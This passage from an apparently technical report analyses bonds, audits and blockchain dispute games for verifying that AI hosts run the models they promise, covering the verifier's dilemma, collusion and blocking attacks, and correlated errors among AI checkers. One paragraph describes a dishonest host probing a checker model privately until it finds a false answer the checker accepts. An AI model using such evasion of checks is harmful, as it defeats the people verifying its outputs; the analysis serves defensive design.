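Yao and colleagues arrive at a much lower figure for challengers. Their condition is

*S* > *C*<sub>ch</sub> / (*α*<sub>ch</sub>(1 − *ε*<sub>1</sub>)),

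where *C*<sub>ch</sub> is the challenger's cost and *α*<sub>ch</sub> its share of the penalty. With the whole penalty and a perfectly accurate check, $0.004 would be enough. But this condition assumes that the host is guilty, so it leaves out the cost of the 999 checks that find nothing.

Blockchain economists call this problem the verifier's dilemma. If the bonds work, hosts stop cheating, so checks find nothing. Volunteers then stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes the same problem in checking how a developer trained a model, and notes that earlier work in that area typically assumed honest verifiers.

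Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, worked out where this cycle can settle. Both sides act at random, at rates that leave neither with anything to gain by changing. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *R* the asserter's deposit, *L* the checker's loss when a false claim gets through, and *U* the asserter's gain from it. If the checker receives the whole deposit for finding a false claim, then

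share of claims that are false = *c* / (*R* + *L*)

share of claims checked = *U* / (*R* + *U*).

The table applies these formulas to the hosted model, with *c* at $0.004, *U* at $0.002 and *L* at zero.

| Deposit | False outputs | Outputs that volunteers check |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 200 |
| $4 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| $40 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| $4,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 2 million |

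As Mamageishvili and Felten point out, a larger deposit leads to less checking because it makes cheating rarer. With a $4 deposit, a million outputs would include about 1,000 false ones, and volunteers would probably catch one or none of them. Customers would still be fairly safe, because false outputs would be rare.

Rollups are in a better position. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, and a successful fraud is worth $1 billion. The temptation to cheat is so large that the checker examines 99.9 percent of claims. Adding checkers does not make a false claim more likely to be caught. With 12 checkers, each checks only 44 percent of the time, and the chance that all 12 miss a false claim is still about one in 1,000.

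These results assume that people check claims only for money. If one answer in 1,000 is false, a customer who would lose more than $4 by relying on a false answer has reason to check without any reward. A company about to act on a contract ruling might have that much at stake, but not somebody asking for a recipe. Mamageishvili and Felten expect altruism and concern for reputation to make real systems safer than their model. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, doubt that anyone will keep donating computing power to a large public system.

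There is little evidence from practice. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) reported that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem, because rollups still relied on central operators to order their transactions.

### Operator's inequality

Shi and Joo's protocol, Operator, relies on a single rule for everyone who posts a bond:

*B* > *F*/*P*,

where *B* is the bond and *F* the cost of challenging. Shi and Joo first define *P* as the estimated probability that an error exists. They then use the same symbol for the chance that somebody challenges a false result, and in their conclusion for the chance of detecting an error. These can be very different numbers. With *F* at $0.004, a one-in-1,000 chance of error requires a $4 bond, while a 5 percent chance of a challenge requires only $0.08.

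Under the first definition, the required bond grows without limit as false outputs become rarer. The bond must exceed $4,000 if one output in a million is false, and no bond is large enough to make checking profitable if none are. Shi and Joo conclude that truth-telling is the stable outcome, but if everyone told the truth, challengers would lose the profit that is supposed to sustain truth-telling.

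Under the second definition, the inequality leaves out what the asserter gains by lying. An $0.08 bond would not deter an asserter who stands to gain $10,000 and has a 5 percent chance of being challenged.

The problem is worse if challengers must risk money before seeing the evidence, as with EigenAI's encrypted answers. Shi and Joo note that posting a bond raises a challenger's expected cost. If a challenger had to post $1 without knowing whether the claim was true, and one claim in 1,000 was false, the asserter's bond would have to exceed about $1,003.

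### Winning back the bond

Even a large bond does not deter a dishonest asserter that can recover it. One way to recover it is for the asserter to enter its own challenger. Lee's *Hollow Victory* describes another method, which needs no accomplice. Once honest challengers appear, the asserter auctions the right to win first. It can sell that right because it controls how quickly it answers each dispute. Challengers who expect nothing if they come second will bid nearly the whole reward.

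Lee calculates the asserter's average loss as

(1 − *α*)*D* + 2*μ*/(*n* + 1),

where *D* is the deposit, *α* the share paid as a reward, *n* the number of bidders, and *μ* the width of the range in which their valuations fall. With a $280 deposit, a 90 percent reward, nine bidders and a $10 range, the asserter loses only $30. Paying challengers a larger share of the deposit therefore makes the attack cheaper.

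Lee probably overstates how many challengers would bid. The average winner in this example makes $1 before costs, and Lee treats bidding as worthwhile if it costs less than that. But each bidder wins only one auction in nine, so entering earns an average of 11 cents before costs. The attack does not need many bidders, though. With two, the asserter would lose about $35.

One remedy is to hold the reward until all challenges to a claim have finished, so that the asserter can't sell the position of first challenger. But attackers could then copy a pending challenge to get a share of the reward. Another remedy is to have challengers publish a hash of their decision and reveal it later, which hides their intentions but requires extra transactions. For a single chat answer, those transactions could cost more than the check.

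A system can also destroy part of the deposit so that no accomplice can recover it, but this reduces the reward for honest challengers. If the system destroys half the deposit in the hosted-model example, a volunteer needs the total penalty to exceed $8 instead of $4.

In the December 2025 model by Lee and colleagues, a minority of the challengers collude with the asserter. If only one challenger can win and the asserter sells priority, the colluding challengers can outbid the others because their payments go to their own side. Splitting the reward among all successful challengers avoids this.

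Suppose there are ten challengers, four of them accomplices, and the designers want the dishonest side to lose at least 80 percent of its deposit. The four accomplices recover 40 percent of the reward, so the reward can be at most half the deposit. If each challenger spends $0.004, the model requires a deposit of $0.08. Like TAO's condition, this calculation assumes the claim is false. If only one claim in 1,000 is false and challengers must cover the cost of all their checks, the deposit has to be $80.

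Newer rollups that settle disputes with a single cryptographic proof may make the race for the reward less fair. Lee and colleagues point out that a dishonest asserter knows about its own fraud, so it can prepare the winning proof before anyone else has seen the claim.

### Paying for checks that find nothing

Random audits avoid the dilemma because checkers are paid whether or not they find fraud. In TAO, users fund the audits through service fees. Auditing 5 percent of outputs at $0.004 each adds $0.0002 to the average cost of an output, a tenth of what the host saves by cheating. The $0.04 penalty then deters cheating no matter how rare it becomes. If a committee of 30 had to rerun each audited output, the added fee would be $0.006 per output, or three times the host's saving.

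Audits are good at exposing a host that cheats regularly. In an example from *IMMACULATE* (2026), a host cheats on 10 percent of requests and each check detects only 1 percent of bad responses. About 3,000 audits would give a 95 percent chance of catching the host, however many requests the service handles. If every check were exact, the same number of audits would give the same chance of catching a host that cheats on one request in 1,000, at a cost of about $12. But a host that falsified one valuable answer among a billion would almost certainly escape detection.

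Partial checks take less work but require larger penalties. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes proving randomly chosen parts of a model's computation. In its example of a 70-billion-parameter model, the audit has a 3-in-161 chance of finding a single false part. The penalty must be about 54 times the gain from cheating if the system audits every output, and 537 times if it audits one in ten. For a $0.002 gain, those penalties are about $0.11 and $1.07.

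Paid auditors can also cheat. If one output in 1,000 is false, an auditor who approves everything without looking is right 99.9 percent of the time. TAO's payments could also bias verdicts. Audit committee members receive a fixed fee if they clear the host and a share of the penalty if they convict it, so they have a financial reason to prefer one verdict unless the two amounts are equal.

Alves and colleagues suggest using fees to reward EigenAI's penalty-free audits, but someone would still have to open a full challenge before the host lost any money.

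Attention tests check whether the checkers are working. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes that a smart contract occasionally pick one registered checker and demand two hashes that only somebody who had done the computation should know. A checker who can't answer in time pays a penalty. Staying attentive is worthwhile if

cost of checking ≤ test rate × penalty / number of checkers.

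This condition does not depend on the rate of cheating, so checkers have a reason to work even if every asserter is honest. For a rollup that posts a result every ten minutes, Lee estimates that checking costs about $0.14 per result. With ten checkers and a $498 penalty, the contract needs to run a test on only 0.28 percent of results, and each checker is tested about every 75 days. With 1,000 checkers, it would have to run a test on 28 percent of results.

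*It Takes Two* (2024) presents a theorem that no incentive scheme can make it stable for both sides to always be honest. This is too broad as worded, because Mamageishvili and Felten reach such an outcome with a similar test, in which checkers must sometimes post a response that depends on the correct result. The explanation given for the theorem applies to schemes that reward checkers only for catching cheats.

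Even with the tests, somebody has to pay the checkers a regular fee, because nobody would register just to face penalties. Mamageishvili and Felten find that the average payment can't fall below the cost of the checks. If ten checkers examined every output of the hosted model, the fees would come to at least $0.04 per output, or 20 times what the host saves by cheating. A lazy checker might also get the answers from a friend. And the tests need a definite answer that only someone who did the check would know, which is hard to find if the claim is that an agent behaved properly.

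A third option is to plant errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that some people who are paid to check won't look, and that nobody will check if they are paid only for finding errors and errors are rare. Their system, TrueBit, therefore forces the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer in about one task per thousand. It pays that party for the wrong answer and awards a jackpot to whoever finds the error.

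In the hosted-model example, the jackpot would have to exceed $4 for each checker. With one planted error per 1,000 outputs, $4 averages out to $0.004 per output, which is the cost of checking every output once. Users would presumably pay for the jackpot through higher fees, and some would have to wait for a correct answer while the planted error remained in place.

The jackpot also gives people a reason to cheat. A host that knows about a planted error could tip off an accomplice, or pass off a real fraud as a planted error to discourage challengers. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system. For AI models, the planted errors would also have to resemble real fraud, such as an answer from a slightly smaller model, or checkers could learn to spot the planted ones and ignore everything else.

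*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the jackpots and giving each task to several parties. Each party mixes a private secret into a hashed record of its work, so it can't copy another party's record. This gives checkers a more regular income, but the customer pays for every computation at least twice.

### Do cheap AI checkers change the result?

A cheap AI model is little help in checking claims about computation, because an exact check requires rerunning the promised model. It could help more with claims about conduct or quality, by reading an agent's records or looking for mistakes in an answer. If the cost of a check fell from $0.004 to $0.00004, a penalty of $0.04 would cover volunteers' costs when one output in 1,000 was false.

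Cheaper checks would reduce cheating, but they would not make volunteers check more often. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the share of claims checked depends on the deposit and the gain from cheating, not on the cost of a check. With a $4 deposit, false outputs would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, but volunteers would still check only about one in 2,000. This supports Shi and Joo's view that better models would strengthen their protocol. But if checks become 100 times cheaper and errors 100 times rarer, the bond that volunteers need stays the same.

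These calculations also assume that the checker recognizes any false claim it checks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on the same fixed claims and found that both models accepted 13.3 percent of the false ones. The correlation between their errors was 0.25. If both models in a pair erred equally often, each would accept about 29 percent of false claims, and the second would accept nearly half of those that had fooled the first. Detectors that read the models' internal states lowered the share that both accepted to 9.1 percent because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated.

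Choosing a better or cheaper checker does not necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialized judges. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main specialized judge, even when given more computing power, so combining the two kinds of judge improved the results very little.

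To check a claim about computation, the checker needs to run the same model as the asserter, because agreement then shows that the host ran what it promised. But if the claim is that an answer is true, a checker running the same model is likely to repeat the asserter's mistake. A dishonest asserter could also run the checker's model privately until it found a false answer that the checker accepted. The chance of detection would then be close to zero, too low for a bond of any size to deter the asserter.

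Shi and Joo recommend independent and diverse verifiers, and suggest as a rule of thumb that having more of them makes a system safer. That rule is weak when the verifiers make the same mistakes. A checker with separate evidence, such as a database log of what an agent deleted, would probably add more safety than another model reading the same text.

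## Would Bitcoin be a workable place to settle disputes about AI?

If a developer backed a claim about its model with money in an ordinary escrow account, the escrow agent might release the bond early to please a large customer, or because a government that favored the developer ordered it to. On Bitcoin, no agent holds the money. Once the participants have signed the transactions for a dispute, the bond can be paid out only in the ways they agreed to and the deadlines can't change, provided at least one signer has actually deleted its key.

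This rigidity also makes mistakes permanent. If an honest host loses its bond because of a faulty predicate, nobody can return the bond, whereas Optimism's foundation and security council can recover bonds that a bug has misdirected. A government could also pressure participants without touching the ledger, for example by ordering the auditors it licenses not to challenge claims.

The bond's value also isn't fixed. A bond of 0.02 bitcoin worth $1,000 at setup deters half as much fraud if the price halves. Bitcoin had just hit a two-year low when Constantin (2026) covered a US government warning about cryptography on December 3 in *Prince: 'assume anything that uses RSA' after NSA encryption guidance*. An Ethereum contract could hold tokens pegged to the dollar instead, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them.

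### Proving the computation first

BATTLE settles a dispute by using a garbled circuit to check a short proof. A host accused of running the wrong model would have to prove cryptographically that it ran the right one, which takes the heavy computation that challenge games were meant to avoid. But the host would need proofs only for disputed answers, because under FLEX it publishes the proof after the challenger has posted a bond.

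Proving a single answer is becoming practical. Sable's proving time of 92 seconds fits easily into a one-day timelock period. Lerner and Futoransky require each period to cover the longest local computation plus the longest time an attacker could block a transaction. If a proof took two days, each period would grow from one day to about three, and a dispute with one challenger, which can last seven periods, would take up to about 21 days.

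The proof also has to be short. At the rate behind the $160 estimate for 128 bytes, a 100 KB proof would fill ten Bitcoin blocks and cost $125,000. A host whose software produced long proofs would have to make a second, shorter proof that the first one was valid.

Each challenger has its own garbled circuit with its own input keys, so the host must publish its proof separately for each one, which would cost $3,200 for 20 challengers. Lerner and Futoransky considered having the host publish once for everyone, but that would reveal the keys to every circuit, including those of challengers who had not objected. A circuit is not safe to reuse once its keys are revealed. This matters little to a bridge that expects few disputes, but an AI host that fought 1,000 disputes with one auditor would use up 1,000 circuits, or 50 to 500 GB at the sizes Lerner and Futoransky assume.

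The challenger's private check must also reproduce the circuit's arithmetic exactly. A challenger that reran the model with ordinary GPU software might see a rounding difference, object, and lose its bond because the proof was valid.

Simple rules about agents suit this method better than large models do. Checking that an agent emailed only approved addresses takes very little computation, so the provider could prove it quickly, and a zero-knowledge proof would keep the emails private. The proof would still depend on an accurate record of what the agent did. Training is much harder to prove. Even if proving took only 100 times as much computation as training, a one-month run would take more than eight years to prove on the same hardware.

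### Narrowing the dispute first

The parties could instead search for the first operator they disagree about, as in TAO, and settle only that operator. Each step of the search would need two moves on Bitcoin, one for the host to publish hashes and one for the challenger to pick a slice. Yao and colleagues built their TAO prototype on an Ethereum test network, so the Bitcoin times and fees below are rough calculations rather than published estimates.

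With one day allowed per move, the 13 two-way steps for Qwen3-8B would take up to 26 days, while a three-step search would take up to six days. Settling the last operator with FLEX would add about five days. If the honest party always replied at once and its opponent stalled, the 13 steps would take about 13 days.

Searching in fewer steps requires publishing more data. A two-way step needs one new 32-byte hash, which costs about $40 to publish at the rate above, while a 12-way step needs 11 hashes and costs about $440. For BERT-large, cutting the search from 11 steps to three would save 16 days but raise the host's total fees from $440 to $1,320. A more compact type of signature could reduce both totals. Neither total includes the cost of showing that each slice belongs to the published model.

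Small claims may also not need a full day per move, since the period only has to be long enough to make blocking a transaction unprofitable. Bitcoin traded at around $44,000 on December 5, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). At that price and a fee of 2.2 satoshis per virtual byte, filling an hour's blocks costs about $5,800. One-hour moves might therefore protect a $1,000 claim, and 26 of them would take about a day. But one attack would stop every dispute with a move due in that hour, so the claims at stake would have to total less than $5,800. Both sides' computers would also have to be ready to respond at any time of day.

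A proof of the whole computation looks better for a dispute about one answer, because it replaces a long search with a single reply. For a training run, narrowing the dispute by repeated halving may be the only option. Finding the first wrong step among a million takes 20 halvings, or up to 40 days if each move can take a day, and the parties would then have to search within that step.

### Bitcoin, Ethereum or a trusted coordinator

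A smart contract can limit how long the whole search takes by giving each side a total time budget, like a chess clock. If each side has a week, the search can't last more than two weeks, however many steps it takes. BATTLE has no such clock, so every move needs its own full time allowance.

The difference in fees is smaller. A TAO dispute uses about 2 million gas on Ethereum, which costs about $5 at the earlier price of 1 gwei per unit of gas. The newer Bitcoin designs cost about $9 to $38 per dispute when fees are low, not counting the work of making the proof. Congestion could raise either figure steeply. At 200 gwei, the TAO dispute would cost $1,000, and at a busy-period fee rate, the $38 Bitcoin dispute would cost about $860. Fees are far lower on rollups such as Base, where Hua and colleagues paid less than a cent per complaint against an agent's provider.

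TAO doesn't need a blockchain. Its coordinator has to store commitments, enforce deadlines and hold bonds, and Yao and colleagues describe a trusted central coordinator as a straightforward option. They chose Ethereum because it already provides authenticated logs, fair time limits and a way to manage bonds. An ordinary company acting as coordinator could run the search as fast as the parties could recompute the slices. It could also examine confidential evidence, which matters for claims about a developer's internal conduct.

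| | Bitcoin | Ethereum or a rollup | Trusted coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per dispute when fees are low | about $9 to $160 | under 1 cent to $5 | set by the coordinator |
| Longest 13-step search | 26 days, with one-day moves | two weeks, with a week per side | possibly hours |
| What the referee can check | signatures, hashes and, through a garbled circuit, a short proof | a small computation or a short proof | anything, including private evidence |
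| Who can challenge | parties enrolled at setup, in BATTLE | anyone, if the contract allows it | anyone the coordinator admits |
| Who can change the rules midway | nobody, if one signer deleted its key | whoever can upgrade the contract | the coordinator, or a court with power over it |

Ethereum can offer much of Bitcoin's protection against interference, because a contract's authors can leave out any power to change it. The remaining risk is a change to the ledger itself, which Ethereum's community made in 2016 to reverse a large theft. That precedent might worry a challenger facing a very powerful developer, but it hardly matters for a $1,000 dispute about a chat answer.

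A developer could also use Bitcoin only to date its evidence. Putting a hash of the evidence in an ordinary transaction costs about 20 cents at the low fee rate above and shows that the hash existed by that time. A coordinator could then hold the bond and examine the evidence in private. The coordinator might still rule unfairly, but the developer could not alter the evidence undetected.

### Auditors and the public

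BATTLE's fixed list of challengers could suit accredited auditors. An auditing firm could exchange garbled circuits with each host, sign the transactions for each new claim, and keep money and computers ready. A customer who received one suspicious answer could do none of this afterward, and would have to give an auditor the prompt and persuade the auditor that the case was worth a bond.

Enrollment would also give the host influence over who audits it, because the host must take part in setup. A host could refuse to sign with its toughest critic. A regulator could prevent this by requiring hosts to enroll every accredited auditor, but the government would then control the list of challengers, which would undo part of the independence that Bitcoin was supposed to provide.

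BitVM2 lets any observer disprove a false claim without enrolling first, but its full test dispute cost about $16,000 in fees, which few people would risk over a chat answer.

Lerner and Futoransky describe an optional feature of BATTLE that could be useful to auditors because it bars a party that has lost to several different opponents. At setup, the party commits to a secret that can disable it and splits the secret into encrypted shares. Each loss unlocks one share, and anyone who collects enough shares can recover the secret and publish it. After that, the party can't make or dispute claims in the same setup. With a threshold of three, a single hardware fault would not bar an honest host, but losing to three different auditors would. A barred host could still try to enroll again under a new name.

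### If the cryptography fails

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics.

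BATTLE moves money with Schnorr signatures, which depend on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. If someone could calculate private keys from public ones on that curve, deleting the keys would no longer protect a bond, because an attacker could recalculate them and sign a transaction that sent the money anywhere. The Lamport signatures that carry the proof depend on hash functions, so this attack wouldn't break them, but they don't control the money.

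No lab or government agency has said that secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, is affected, according to *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026). Stone also cites a December 7 New York Times report that the weakness involves elliptic curves, with one source saying that only a weaker version appears exposed. Constantin reported that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the government's guidance that 256-bit curves might be broken. Bitcoin's curve is 256-bit, but Valsorda made that inference before the companies' statement.

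The proofs may be a more immediate problem for challenge games. The Ethereum Foundation has warned that a cryptographic system used by privacy apps is vulnerable to today's computers, although it considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak, urges Tornado Cash users*). Stone reports that the foundation has called the BN254 curve insecure. Lerner and Futoransky give 128 bytes as the size of a typical proof, which matches Groth16 proofs on BN254, but they don't specify a curve.

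Someone who could break the curve could probably forge such proofs. A dishonest host could then "prove" that it had run the promised model, and an honest challenger would lose its bond. Disputes on Ethereum that rely on BN254 proofs would have the same weakness. On Bitcoin, moving to the larger curve BLS12-381 would require new garbled circuits and raise the publication cost to about $240, because its Groth16 proofs take 192 bytes. The move would help only if BLS12-381 turned out to be sound. TAO's commitments use SHA-256 hashes, so the evidence in a search that ended with a committee's vote would not depend on either curve.

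Bitcoin's developers are preparing for a weakness in its signatures. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues (2026) made post-quantum signatures their top priority on December 3. The nine developers know of no concrete attack and have no private information. They plan to draft proposals by the end of January 2027, and Bitcoin's users will decide whether to adopt them.

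Switching would be harder for a challenge game than for an ordinary wallet. A wallet's owner can send the money to a new kind of address, but a bond in a pre-signed graph can move only through the transactions already signed. Unless those transactions included an exit, the participants would have to wait for the dispute to end.

The new signatures could also be too large for a big tournament. BATTLE's participants merge their Schnorr signatures into one that takes 64 bytes however many people sign. With ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, each signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, and the standard provides no way to merge them. A transaction would need about 48 KB for 20 signers and about 2.4 MB, more than half a Bitcoin block, for 1,000. The developers have not yet said which scheme they will propose.

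AI developers may also be the first to learn about a flaw in the cryptography that the game depends on. Anthropic identified the elliptic-curve weakness in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026). The companies told the US government before the public and have restricted access to the details. If a future flaw affected Bitcoin's signatures, the developer behind a disputed claim and one government might be the only parties able to use it to move the bond.

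## How much capital would AI claims tie up, and what would a cap do?

Suppose a company hosts an open model and gives 1,000,000 answers a day, each with a claim that the advertised model produced it. Challengers have one day to object, a dispute lasts seven days, and each dispute ties up $40 of the challenger's money. The $40 is the smallest bond that Lerner and Futoransky's fee estimates would allow. At the $320 per dispute used in the earlier examples, the challenger would need eight times as much.

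A challenger needs enough money to cover all its open disputes at once. If the company gives 1,000 false answers a day, the challenger stakes $40,000 a day for a week before the first stakes come back.

| False answers per day | Disputes open at once | Challenger's money locked up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | $2,800 |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | $280,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,000,000 | $280 million |

The host's bonds grow the same way. At any moment, a million answers are open to challenge. If the host saves $0.002 per answer by cheating and has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, a bond of $0.04 per answer is enough to deter it, for a total of $40,000. Matching the challenger's stake of $40 per answer would take $40 million.

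With the smaller bond, nobody would challenge, because the winner would gain at most 4 cents from a dispute that ties up $40 for a week. A host that falsifies 1,000 answers a day saves only $2 a day, and stopping it would tie up $280,000.

Capping live answers would shut down most of the service. If the cap had to be low enough that a challenger with $280,000 could afford to contest every live answer at once, it would allow 7,000 live answers. With a one-day window, the host could give at most 7,000 answers a day, or 0.7 percent of its normal traffic.

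### One claim an hour

The host can instead make one claim an hour, using a batch commitment, which is a single hash that binds the host to all the answers it gave in that hour. Each batch covers about 41,667 answers. One false answer is enough to defeat the claim, so a challenger never needs more than one dispute per batch. With 24 batches a day and seven-day disputes, at most 168 disputes can be open at once, tying up $6,720, even if every answer is false.

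Batching also saves fees. Recording one of Yao and colleagues' commitments on Ethereum costs roughly 57 cents, so a million separate commitments a day would cost $565,000, while 24 batched commitments a day would cost less than $14.

Batching does not reduce the total bond needed to deter the host, because one batch can contain 41,667 cheats, which together save the host about $83. If a dishonest batch has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the bond for each batch must be about $1,667, and 24 such bonds still total $40,000.

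That money now gives challengers a better reason to look for false answers. A volunteer who spends about $4 to find one, as in the earlier example, can win up to $1,667. But only one challenger can collect. After that, there is no bond left to reward a customer who finds another false answer from the same hour, or to back the host's honest answers from that hour.

The host could further reduce the capital a challenger needs by copying rollups, where each claim builds on the previous one. Every hourly claim would then cover all the earlier batches that were not yet final. A challenger would need only one dispute, against the earliest false batch, because defeating that claim would defeat every later one. But one baseless challenge would also delay every later batch, just as a dispute on Arbitrum delays all pending withdrawals.

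### Finding the false answer

The host builds the batch commitment as a Merkle tree, with one entry for each answer together with its prompt and settings. For 41,667 answers, the tree has 16 levels.

A challenger who knows which answer is false submits that answer's hash and the 16 neighboring hashes on the path to the top, about 512 bytes in all. The referee recomputes the path to confirm that the answer belongs to the batch, and ignores the other 41,666 answers. The dispute then continues as it would for a single answer, narrowing to the first wrong token and then to the first wrong operator.

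A challenger that has rerun the whole batch can build its own tree and find a disputed answer by the usual halving search, which takes 16 steps here. The search works only if honest machines produce identical results, so challengers with different hardware should name the suspicious answer directly.

A host could also leave a false answer out of the batch. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, warn that checking committed items shows nothing about items the holder never committed. Customers therefore need signed receipts. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which the machine that runs the model and the gateway that assigns the job both sign a receipt for each answer. A job without a receipt goes to a refund or dispute process, so the machine's owner can't hide a job and still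 get paid for it.

To keep other customers' prompts private during a dispute, Karamuk and colleagues mix a random secret value into each item's hash. Without that value, an outsider who sees a neighboring hash can't test guesses about the prompt behind it.

### A cap of 24 batches

Suppose the rules allow at most 24 live batches. This doesn't normally slow the host, because it posts 24 batches a day and each becomes final after one day. A challenger needs $960 instead of $6,720 to contest every live batch.

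An attacker can cheaply block most of this service's claims by challenging each batch as soon as the host posts it. Each challenge keeps the batch live for seven days instead of one, so the host can post only 24 batches a week, or about 3.4 a day. The attacker loses every challenge, but at $40 each this costs only about $960 a week. If the batches stay the same size, about 6 million of the week's 7 million answers are not covered by any claim.

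The host would have to turn those customers away or serve them without a guarantee. The second option would tempt a dishonest host to arrange the attack itself. Its accomplice would lose the $40 stakes to the host, so the attack would cost them little more than fees. The host would save about $12,000 a week by running a cheaper model for the 6 million unbacked answers.

An honest host could respond by making the batches larger. With 291,667 answers in each, 24 batches would cover a week's traffic. The bond on each batch would have to rise to about $11,667, so the host would have $280,000 locked up instead of $40,000. At 5 percent interest, the extra $240,000 would cost about $230 a week. The attack would then be only a nuisance, provided the host could raise the money. This response works only if the cap applies to batches, because larger batches would use up a cap on answers just as fast.

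In this example, batching reduces the most capital a challenger could need from $280 million to $6,720. The cap reduces it by another $5,760 but gives attackers a way to block the service, so a host that batches its answers might do better without a cap.

### Charging more for a challenge

A larger challenger bond would make blocking more expensive. Arbitrum sets its bonds partly based on the cost of delay. In October 2024, it calculated that delaying withdrawals of $3.4 billion by a week would cost users about $3.27 million at 5 percent interest, and recommended a bond larger than that.

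The same reasoning gives a minimum bond for the capped service. If the host charges half a cent per answer and turns away 6 million requests a week, it loses $30,000 in weekly revenue. A competitor that captured all of that revenue would be willing to lose up to $1,250 on each of 24 challenges, so the bond would have to exceed that. An honest challenger contesting all 24 batches would then need more than $30,000 instead of $960.

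A customer would have to put up $1,250 to challenge one suspicious answer that cost half a cent. Even a customer who was sure of winning might not be able to spare the money for a week. Volunteers and small auditing firms would drop out for the same reason, leaving mainly large companies and funds. Teixeira treats this kind of exclusion as a failure of the system, arguing that anyone should be able to defend a rollup without significant capital. But Shoup objected that Dave's low bonds make delay too cheap, and low bonds also make the $960 attack possible.

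A rising scale would be a compromise. The first open challenge could require $40, the second $80, and so on up to $960 for the 24th. Blocking all 24 batches would then cost $12,000 a week, while a lone challenger would still pay $40. But during an attack, the attacker could take the cheap places first and leave an honest challenger to pay the higher prices.

### Pools and loans

In BoLD, as Alvarez and colleagues describe it, people who can't afford a bond can share one. Someone creates a pool contract for the claim they believe is correct. Others run their own software to check that claim, then deposit any amount. Once the pool is full, anyone can trigger the contract to post the bond, and contributors can withdraw their money after the claim wins.

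A pool divides the cost among its members without reducing the total. A thousand people could cover $280,000 with $280 each, but if every answer were false and the host did not batch them, each person would need $280,000. Pool members also share one reward. Lee and colleagues count a pool as a single challenger because only the pool's address appears in the protocol.

Pooling would be harder for AI answers than for rollups. Anyone can download a rollup's data and verify a claim before contributing. If a customer's prompt is private, the customer would have to show it to strangers or ask them to trust an auditor. The pool would also have to fill within a day, compared with about a week on Arbitrum.

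Attackers can pool their money too, and *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, points out that they can do this through smart contracts without trusting one another. They may also have more reason to contribute, because a successful attack on a rollup can give them everything the rollup holds, while the defenders gain none of that money by winning. The imbalance is much smaller for a chat service whose host saves a fifth of a cent per false answer.

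A challenger with proof that an answer is false might borrow the bond instead. At 10 percent annual interest, borrowing $40 for a week costs about 8 cents, and borrowing $280,000 costs about $540.

If a smart contract could check the proof and make such loans automatically, it could also reject the false claim immediately, and nobody would need a bond. Loans are therefore useful mainly when the lender can check something the referee can't, for example by rerunning the whole model.

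Lending is also safer when an exact calculation decides the dispute. If a committee decided instead and wrongly rejected 5 percent of valid challenges, the lender would lose an average of $2 on every $40 loan, about 26 times the interest.

A standing fund could avoid the rush. Arbitrum suggests that a blockchain's owner could include the cost of lending money to one honest proposer in its security budget. A group of large customers could do the same for an auditor. At 5 percent interest, keeping $6,720 available for the batched service would cost $336 a year.

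### More time to find the money

Another remedy is to let a challenger register an objection within the window and post the bond later. Lerner and Futoransky's BATTLE already separates these steps, with one transaction to register the challenger and another to fund its dispute. The dispute component has a setting for how long the challenger may wait between the two, but it is zero for challengers in Phase 2, so the separation currently gives them no extra time.

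A longer delay would help challengers handle a sudden burst of false answers. Suppose the host gives 7,000 false answers in one day, without batching them, and the only challenger has $40,000. It can register all 7,000 objections but fund only 1,000 at a time. If it gets back only its own stakes, it needs seven rounds of seven days each. If every win doubles its money, it can fund 1,000 disputes, then 2,000, then 4,000, and finish in three weeks.

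Extra time would not help with a steady flow of false answers. If the host gives 1,000 false answers a day, the challenger has 7,000 new disputes to fund every week. With $40,000 and no rewards, it can fund only 1,000 of them, so the backlog grows by 6,000 a week. The challenger still needs $280,000 to keep up.

Free registration would also make blocking easier. An attacker could register against all 24 live batches, never post the bonds, and pay only transaction fees. A $4 deposit at registration, with the other $36 due later, would raise the cost of each attack to only $96. Verifiable agent insurance avoids this problem because users post a bond when they file a complaint.

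The rules could instead lengthen the challenge window when many disputes are open, for example by a day for every 1,000 disputes. Challengers would then have more time to find false answers and raise money. A smart contract could apply this rule automatically, but BATTLE's pre-signed transactions could not.

Longer deadlines would cost this host little, because customers receive their answers immediately and a longer window mainly delays the return of the host's bonds. Extending every window from one day to seven would raise the amount tied up in bonds from $40,000 to $280,000. At 5 percent interest, the extra $240,000 would cost $12,000 a year, or about three thousandths of a cent per answer. On a bridge, where users may be waiting to withdraw billions of dollars, the same delay could cost millions.

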